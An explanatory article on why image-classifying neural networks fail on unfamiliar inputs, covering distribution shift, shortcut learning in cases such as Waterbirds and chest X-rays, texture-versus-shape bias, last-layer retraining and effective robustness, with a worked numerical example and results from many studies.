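# Why neural networks misclassify unfamiliar inputs, and what this means for testing their reliability

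## What are unfamiliar inputs, learned features and the three explanations of error?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "cat" or "landbird". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic steps containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure fits the weights to examples. These networks often label new pictures from the same source as the examples almost without error, but do badly on pictures from elsewhere. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the example of a network that has to tell cows from camels. If the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and the camels on sand, the network may label pictures by the ground and ignore the animal.

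Researchers disagree about why neural networks misclassify unfamiliar inputs. Some blame the features that networks learn, some the statistics of the data, and some the way the two interact. The answer affects how a network should be tested before use, because a fault inside the network and a mismatch between two sets of data call for different tests.

### Training and the held-out test

Training starts with a collection of inputs x, each paired with its correct label y. A loss function measures how wrong each output is, and the training procedure adjusts the weights, a small batch of examples at a time, to reduce the average loss. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this average is a substitute for the expected loss over the whole population from which the examples came. Engineers want that expected loss to be low, but nobody can observe the full population. The training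 distribution is the probability distribution of inputs and labels in that population.

A large network can reach a low loss on its training examples simply by memorising them, so engineers hold back part of the data as a test set and count the errors there. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the test error estimates the expected error if the test examples played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. With 10,000 test images and an error rate of 5%, the standard error of this estimate is only about 0.2 percentage points.

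The estimate holds only for the distribution that supplied the test examples. Engineers usually split one collection at random, so this is usually the training distribution, and none of the three conditions concerns where the system will be used. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Testing it on a random held-out portion of the same samples would have confirmed that score, even though the blood test would have been useless in a clinic.

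### Shifts in inputs, labels and the relation between them

A distribution shift is a difference between the probabilities of inputs or labels in training and in use. The joint probability of an input x and a label y can be written as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y). Each standard type of shift changes one factor in one of these products and keeps the other factor fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

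When the label frequencies shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, during a flu outbreak a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu still produces the same symptoms.

In concept shift, the relation between input and label, P(y | x), changes even if the inputs do not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a newspaper article that counts as local news in one city but not in another.

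Papers use these terms differently. When a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is shown a fox, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls this semantic shift, its term for a change in P(y | x), while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* treats a new class as label shift. The type of shift also doesn't determine how much harm it does. According to *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), many shifts don't affect a given model's performance, and some improve it.

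An unfamiliar input, or out-of-distribution input, is a single input that is very improbable under the training distribution. Shifts concern whole populations, and they can happen without any unfamiliar inputs. The flu outbreak changes how many patients have flu, but it doesn't have to bring in a patient unlike those the doctor has seen before.

### What "feature" means

The word "feature" causes much confusion in this literature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for using it to mean both something inside a model and a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. They recommend the philosophers' distinction between a representation's vehicle (the internal state that carries the information) and its content (what the information is about).

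There is also a use in between, for a number that the network computes from the input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) keeps all of these apart with one formula. If a(x) is the list of activity levels in one layer of the network, then

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

A zebra's stripes are a property of the world, whereas the number f₁(x), the network's stripe score, measures how strongly the network registers stripes in picture x. The vector φ₁ is the direction in which the layer's activity moves as the score rises. A network's stripe score can be high on a picture without stripes, and two networks can compute nearly the same score along quite different directions.

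The formula is a hypothesis about how networks store information, and interpretability researchers, who study networks' internal workings, have not agreed on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary and components of a circuit as things called "features". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows features to be curved surfaces as well as straight directions, and requires that raising or suppressing a feature change the model's behaviour as the concept would suggest.

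"Feature" can mean a property of the world, a quantity that a network computes from an input and uses in its answer, or a pattern of internal activity. The second sense is the most useful for explaining errors, so we can call the first a "cue" and the third a "direction". A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, grass may predict the label "cow" in the training images but not reliably in others.

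### Adversarial examples and naturally unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a network misclassifies it while people do not. In the best-known case, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner reproduces in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a network labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too faint for people to notice. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a common method of searching for such alterations. The method changes the image step by step to push the network's loss as high as possible while keeping the total alteration within a fixed limit.

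The limits are small. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compares them with the distances between real images, measured as the largest difference at any one pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a typical attack changes no pixel by more than 0.031, while the two most similar training images from different classes are 0.212 apart. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between classes was at least three times the usual alteration in all four image sets they measured, after they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. So an adversarial image of a panda remains much closer to the original than to any image of a gibbon.

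Naturally unfamiliar inputs can differ from the training images by any amount, and nobody has chosen them to fool a particular network. Examples include sketches shown to a network trained on photographs, and familiar objects against new backgrounds. Research on small, bounded alterations does not cover these inputs well. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that this framework cannot capture changes in lighting, weather or camera condition.

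An input is adversarial if it has been altered in a way that fools a given network, and unfamiliar if it is improbable under a given distribution. An image can be both. A photograph with carefully computed static added is close to the original in its pixels, yet a camera would almost never produce it. Protecting against one problem can also worsen the other. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, review evidence that training on adversarial examples can increase a network's reliance on shortcuts, though their own analysis finds conditions under which it reduces that reliance.

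### The three explanations

The first explanation is that the network has learned brittle features, which predict the label on ordinary inputs but stop predicting it when the input is slightly altered or the scene changes. On this view, the fault is in the network, and a better network trained on the same data would not have it.

The explanation from data statistics attributes errors to the data. The data in use may differ from the training data, or the training data may itself make the task hard. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) collects work on the second possibility, including theoretical results that classifiers can resist alterations better when the classes lie further apart. However, closeness between classes cannot fully explain the errors on images. Yang and colleagues proved that an accurate classifier immune to alterations of the usual size exists wherever classes are as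 well separated as those they measured, but ordinary training does not find it.

According to the interaction explanation, some errors arise from the combination of how a network processes data and the statistics of that data, not from either alone. Buckner suggests that certain adversarial errors may be artefacts in this sense, much as a lens flare is produced by the lens and the light together.

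The errors cannot always be divided by percentage between the first two explanations, and a small example shows why.

### A worked example

Suppose neural networks must output +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and half the images show each kind of bird. Every image has two cues. The object cue represents the bird and always equals the label. The background cue is +3 for water and −3 for land, and its sign matches the label's in 95% of training images. Each network multiplies the cues by its weights, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum.

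Network A gives the bird and the background a weight of 1 each. For a waterbird on water it computes 1 + 3 = 4, which is correct, and for a waterbird on land it computes 1 − 3 = −2, which is wrong. Network B gives the bird a weight of 4 and the background a weight of 1, so for the same two images it computes 4 + 3 = 7 and 4 − 3 = 1, both correct. Landbirds give the same results with the signs reversed. A therefore errs exactly when the background disagrees with the bird, and B never errs. If the background agrees with the bird in only half the images, A misclassifies the other half.

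| | Background agrees in 95% | Background agrees in 50% | Cost of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of network A | 5% | 50% | 45 points |
| Error of network B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Benefit of replacing A with B | 5 points | 50 points | |

Only the inputs have shifted. The label equals the object cue before and after the shift, so P(y | x) is unchanged. If a network received only the background, however, the relation between its input and the label would change.

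*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the error in use as the error on the training distribution plus an increase caused by the shift. That increase depends on the network, and here it is 45 points for A and zero for B. The benefit of switching from A to B also depends on the data, since the switch lowers the error by 5 points before the shift and by 50 after it.

A's 50% error on the shifted data can't be divided uniquely between the network and the data. We can start with B on the original data, where the error is 0, and change one thing at a time. If we replace B with A first, the error rises to 5%, and shifting the data then adds 45 points. If we shift the data first, the error stays at 0, and replacing B with A then adds all 50 points. The network's share is therefore 5 or 50 points depending on the order, and nothing in the example favours either order. The shares would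 be the same in both orders only if the shift raised both networks' error by the same amount.

One possible rule is to use Shapley values from game theory, which average over all the orders and here would assign 27.5 points to the network and 22.5 to the data. *Why did the Model Fail?* uses them to divide a fixed model's loss of performance among several simultaneous shifts. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed relation between inputs and labels by comparing both on a shared set of inputs. Such figures can help in deciding what to repair first, but they depend on the chosen rule or shared set.

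B does at least as well as A on both datasets, which is a good reason to prefer B for those two. It does not show that A is at fault in general, because A can do better on other datasets. Suppose fog reverses the object cue in 10% of images while the background always agrees with the label. A then makes no errors (−1 + 3 = 2 on the foggy images), while B misclassifies the foggy 10% (−4 + 3 = −1).

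The example is less artificial than it looks, although real networks do not simply add two numbers. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, use the fact that some networks trained on pictures and captions represent a scene as roughly the sum of a foreground part and a background part. Wang and colleagues analyse a noisy version of nearly the same set-up, in which the shortcut agrees in 95% of training cases and 50% of test cases. A cue's separability is how cleanly it distinguishes the classes. Their linear classifier gets most of the conflicting cases right only if the stable cue's separability exceeds the shortcut's separability times the shortcut's relative weight, a condition that B meets and A does not.

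Waterbirds is a real dataset with these proportions. It consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the background matches the bird in 95% of training images and half of the test images. Roder and Schweighofer trained networks on it and reported accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached 74.9%, and refitting only the network's last layer, on data that balances the four combinations, raised this to 90.7%. When they removed the 240 training images in which bird and background disagree, ordinary training reached only 33.4%, and refitting the last layer lowered accuracy to 15.1% instead of raising it.

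Without those 240 images, the training labels fit "name the bird" and "name the background" equally well. In the worked example, A and B would both score 100% on a held-out test. Zhao shows more generally that when training never covers a region of inputs, two tasks can agree on all the training data and require opposite answers in that region. No method that uses only those data can then guarantee a low error on both tasks. Roder and Schweighofer still raised accuracy on the worst combination to about 92% without the 240 images by cutting out the birds and pasting them onto other backgrounds, but they first had to decide that the label referred to the bird.

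## Do networks fail because the features they learn are brittle?

Network A in the worked example relied on the background because the background usually matched the label. Researchers call this shortcut learning. On this explanation, errors come from the features the network learned. The explanation is most convincing when the training images also contained a reliable cue that people use easily, because a better network could then have learned that cue from the same images.

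Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, produced the effect on purpose by putting a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in a collection of 9,600 pictures and training networks to tell the animals apart. They scored the networks by AUC, which here is the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, the networks scored 0.92. On pictures where the watermark was equally common on dogs and cats, they scored 0.79, while networks trained on such pictures scored 0.89. The animals' appearance was therefore enough to reach 0.89, but the first set of networks had relied on the watermark instead.

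### Texture against shape

The best-known evidence from ordinary photographs comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers tested four convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters and were then the standard image classifiers. All four had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture belonged to different objects, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. The images covered 16 categories and were made only from pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. The researchers also showed the images briefly to ten people and told them that there was no right answer.

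When people chose either the shape's category or the texture's, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that appears often in this research, the figure was 22.1%, and for the other three networks it ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Networks can classify many ImageNet images from texture alone. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still ranked the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of images. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on these images, the small-patch network had a top-five accuracy of only 10.0%, but a ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. When shape and texture suggested different classes, that ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary images under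 almost every distortion tested, though not under blurring.

This success makes it harder to blame the network for the texture bias. The same architecture learned texture from one dataset and shape from another, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the ImageNet data had induced the bias. The experiment fixed the problem by changing the data, so it does not show that a better network would have avoided the bias when trained on the original photographs.

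### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) supplied the standard medical example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

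The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the first two institutions and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the first set. A separate network identified the institution from the image for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify where it came from.

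Most of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 probably doesn't reflect a loss of diagnostic skill. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, so it did about as well in Indiana as it had within either institution. The 0.931 was high because a network can raise its score on a mixed test set by telling the two institutions apart.

A second experiment gives better evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both institutions had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the shortcut raised the score on the ordinary test and lowered it in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the uncertainty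 intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap, but the networks trained on the four unbalanced mixtures all scored lower there than the one trained on the balanced mixture.

Zech and colleagues inferred the shortcut from scores and heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that seem to influence the network. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested for shortcuts by altering the images themselves. They took all their COVID-positive training images from one source and all the negative ones from another, as was common early in the pandemic. These networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size.

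An intervention like this is more trustworthy than a heat map. Clark and colleagues tested five methods of drawing heat maps, and all of them highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without it. A network can also pass a test at another hospital by relying on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, carried over from one collection to the other.

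How the data was assembled matters here as much as the network. According to *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, differences in sharpness and contrast reveal the label in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists compiled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

### The 2025 re-examination of texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the cat-and-elephant images show a bias towards texture. The "texture" in those images also included colour and bits of outline, and it took up more area because it covered the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which show only shape.

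A more basic problem is that a network may not need the cue it follows in a conflict test. Network A always follows the background when bird and background disagree, so it would score as completely biased towards backgrounds. But if we remove the background by setting its cue to 0, A computes 1 for every waterbird and −1 for every landbird, and makes no errors. The watermark networks similarly did better without the cue, with an AUC of 0.86 on pictures with no watermarks and 0.79 when watermarks were present but uninformative.

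Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy global shape, did the same with a 6 × 6 grid to destroy local shape as well, smoothed away fine texture with a filter, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

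| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

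Their ranking of the cues is less secure than it looks because the alterations differ in strength. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Comparing people with networks is safer, since both saw the same images. On the finely shuffled images, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%. The older finding that people and networks see differently therefore still holds, but the difference is that networks rely more on local shape, rather than on texture.

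The gap also depends on training. A modern recipe with stronger regularisation, more varied alterations of the training images and a longer schedule raised the same ResNet-50 from 28% to 62%. Part of that gain may come from familiarity, because some of the altered training images resemble shuffled ones. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, came closest to people on every cue except colour, where one other network was very slightly closer. A network of the same type and size trained without captions kept 64% under the finer shuffle, compared with CLIP's 76%, so size alone doesn't explain CLIP's result.

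When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of image, the networks relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images. So texture bias is poor evidence that convolutional networks have a built-in flaw. The experiments still support the narrower claim that basic training on ImageNet produces a classifier that fails on altered images people can still recognise.

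### Refitting the last layer

These experiments all measure a network's answers, and a wrong answer can have two causes. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. A network that classifies birds by the background may have no usable bird feature, or it may have one and give it too little weight. It is fair to say that the network learned the wrong features only in the first case.

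Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried to separate the two, starting with Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 trained on the usual version, with 95% agreement, got 73.8% right in its worst group (one combination of bird and background). When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network got 93.7% right for the harder type of bird. A network trained only on birds against grey got 95.5%. The ordinary network, like network A, could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as one that had never seen a misleading background. Its scores for a whole image were also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the addition in the worked example describes this network fairly well.

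The repair that they propose works as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the other weights.
3. Gather a small second dataset with equally many examples from every group, keeping all of the smallest group and a random sample of the others.
4. Run these examples through the frozen layers and record the features that come out.
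5. Fit a new last layer to the recorded features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for ten random balanced samples and averaged the weights.

The frozen layers do not change during this procedure, so if accuracy in the worst group rises, those layers already contained the necessary information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

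Kirichenko and colleagues applied the method to two image datasets with ResNet-50 and to two text datasets with BERT, a language model from 2018. The average in the table weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
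| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences relate | words such as "never" | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of a demographic group | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

The refitted networks came within about three points of Group DRO, or beat it, on all four datasets. Group DRO trains the entire network to reduce its loss on the worst-performing group, and it requires a group label for every training example.

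For Waterbirds and CelebA especially, the network had learned a usable feature alongside the brittle ones, but the last layer gave it too little weight, so "the network learned brittle features" describes the failure poorly. Whether that weight was too little depends on where the network will be used. All four averages fell after refitting, so the original weights were better for the mixture of groups in the training data.

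Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about changes of style and source. In their benchmarks, a network is trained on several kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings, and tested on another, such as sketches. They trained a ResNet-50 on the available kinds, froze it, and fitted a new last layer using labelled examples that included the new kind. This beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to training the entire network with the same extra examples, though a gap of about 5 points remained on a few kinds of image.

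To check whether any network with thousands of features would allow this, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a last layer to a pretrained network that had not trained on the benchmark's images. It did not reliably do well, so ordinary training on the task had made the difference.

The new last layer was trained on labelled examples of the kind of images it would be tested on, which no deployed system would have. Without such examples, the researchers' own method for fitting a last layer scored about 3 points higher than ordinary training on Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects, but more than 3 points lower on one part of another benchmark. Good features are evidently not enough without a way to weight them for the new setting.

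Most of this evidence comes from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by today's standards. CLIP's scores under suppression suggest that pretraining on captions produces more robust classifiers, but they don't show whether CLIP learns better features or learns similar features and weights them better.

### When refitting does not work

Refitting cannot supply a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and another picture, such as a car or truck, in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on the digit alone and got 0% of the mismatched images right. Refitting corrected this when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but it fell well short for cars and trucks, which are much harder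 to recognise than digits. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, refitting worked nearly as well for the vehicles as training without the shortcut.

Texture is an intermediate case. On the older conflict test, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape over texture 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on the repainted images raised this to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on those images from the start. Refitting also lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%.

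A network can also learn a useful feature without separating it from the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used photographs of skin lesions in which 46% of the benign training examples had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby and none of the malignant ones did. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The benign group then had the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy rose by about 13 points rather than 21.

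Le and colleagues then examined individual neurons. Some responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can keep or drop such a neuron, but it can't separate the neuron's response to the lesion from its response to the patch. They used activation maps, a type of heat map, to see what each neuron responded to, and acknowledged that the maps might be inaccurate.

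Refitting also requires balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no gain when the held-out data had the same balance of groups as the training data. Some earlier work had suggested that refitting helped even with such data, but those gains came from methods that balanced the groups indirectly. In CelebA, for instance, blond men make up 1% of the images, and drawing equal numbers of blond and non-blond faces triples their share to about 3%.

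This probably explains why Roder and Schweighofer's refit failed so badly after they removed the 240 Waterbirds images in which bird and background disagree. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without any such images, and it still got 94% right on grey backgrounds. The bird feature was still there, but without examples of disagreement, nothing in the data led the new last layer to give it more weight than the background.

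Balancing also requires someone to identify the groups first. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for when the groups are unknown. On records of heart patients, refitting the last layer with extra weight on the original network's mistakes did substantially worse in the worst group than ordinary training. The paper's own method also starts from the mistakes, but it adjusts the last layer only along the few directions of internal activity where mistakes concentrate. It raised worst-group accuracy from 93.3% to 94.2% on the heart records and from 72.1% to 78.2% on intensive-care records. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that hospitals may learn which groups matter only after a model is in use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the relevant groups changed with new variants, vaccination and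 treatment.

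## Do networks fail because the data they meet differ from their training data?

The last-layer weights that refitting replaces worked well for the mixture of groups in the training data. According to the explanation from data statistics, the same is true of whole networks, which lose accuracy on different data because training fits them to one distribution. If this accounts for most of the error, the size of the loss should depend mainly on the training data and the new data, and networks with quite different designs should lose similar amounts of accuracy under the same shift.

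### The rebuilt test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make the shift as small as possible by repeating the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The new CIFAR-10 images came from the same larger collection as the old ones, and two of the researchers did the labelling, which students had done for the original set. The new ImageNet images came from the photo site Flickr and dated from about the same years as the old ones, and paid online workers again checked them.

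Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and two straight lines describe the results well (all figures in per cent):

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

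Chance cannot explain drops this large, since 10,000 test images give a margin of error of about one point. The slopes are also evidence against overfitting to the test set, a more plausible explanation because researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the old images. Overfitting should have made the later, most heavily tuned models gain less on the new images than on the old ones, but both slopes are above 1, so they gained more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the old and new images differ in distribution, though they could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

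Recht and colleagues also found that models' scores depended heavily on how the test images were selected. Online workers saw grids of candidate images and picked those that showed a given class. The researchers then assembled three ImageNet test sets that differed only in how often workers had picked the images. On the set whose images were picked by an average of 73% of workers, models scored 11.8 points below their results on the original test set. They scored 3.2 points below at 85% and 2.1 points above at 93%. All three sets were correctly labelled, but scores varied about as much between them as among nearly all the convolutional networks in the study.

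This doesn't fully explain the original drop in accuracy. Workers picked the old test images 71% of the time, so by this measure the hardest new set should have been no harder than the old one. People also did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images that the models misclassified most often as they did on the old images.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to recent networks. They then plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its accuracy on the ordinary test, both on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that a straight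 line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes, from ImageNet pictures | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | the rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
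| Wildlife photographs | new camera sites, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | new camera sites, other models | 63 | 0.536 |

The fits are very tight, except for the wildlife photographs. Training for longer, changing the settings or adding more images from the same source moved a model along its line but not off it.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each image a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and suppose the network labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

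Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit scale inverts Φ, so accuracy on that scale is a linear function of s for both test sets, and accuracy on one set is therefore a linear function of accuracy on the other. Suppose the variance of difficulty is 3 in both sets and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 1. The accuracy of a network with skill 2 falls from 84% to 69%, while that of a network with skill 4 falls from 98% to 93%. Recht and colleagues also observed that better networks lose less accuracy.

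The model assumes that a single number describes each network and that the same images are hard for all networks. Networks A and B from the worked example don't fit these assumptions, since fog causes errors in one and unusual backgrounds cause errors in the other. A tight line therefore suggests that the networks in a study differ much more in overall skill than in which cues they use, though the shift tested may not reveal every difference in cues.

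Training on a particular dataset still matters. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks lost some accuracy on the rebuilt test set, but less than networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting CIFAR-10 too closely, and part from the new pictures being harder for current methods in general.

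### Effective robustness

Because better models tend to do better everywhere, high accuracy under shift doesn't show that a model copes unusually well with the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore fit a line to baseline models and measure how far above it another model lies. A model's effective robustness is

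ρ = accuracy under shift − accuracy that the line predicts from the ordinary test

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that one version of CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on the rebuilt test set. The line from Recht and colleagues predicts a score of 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2% on the rebuilt set, so this version's effective robustness is 56.0 − 50.2 = 5.8 points.

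Before CLIP, such gains were rare. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most methods designed to make networks robust did little against natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped against several of them, though not reliably. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 lay 2.1 points above the line for the rebuilt test set, but one trained on 300 million images from Google lay slightly below it.

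A model's effective robustness can also rise when the model gets worse. Suppose the best model in the study by Recht and colleagues answered at random on 32% of images. Its accuracy would fall from 82.9% to about 56% on the original test and from 72.2% to about 49% on the new one. AlexNet, a much older network, also scored about 56% on the original test but only 44% on the new one, so the degraded model would look five points more robust than AlexNet. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a method raises accuracy under shift. On neighbouring frames of video, training on adversarial examples gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but failed this check, because ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version.

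### What made CLIP robust

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images by matching each image to its caption. It classifies a new image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the texts used at test time, and the loss function, which rewards correct matches.

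To test whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained some networks on the images with this text and others on the same images with class labels. At a given accuracy on ImageNet, the two sets of networks were about equally accurate on the shifted test sets, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

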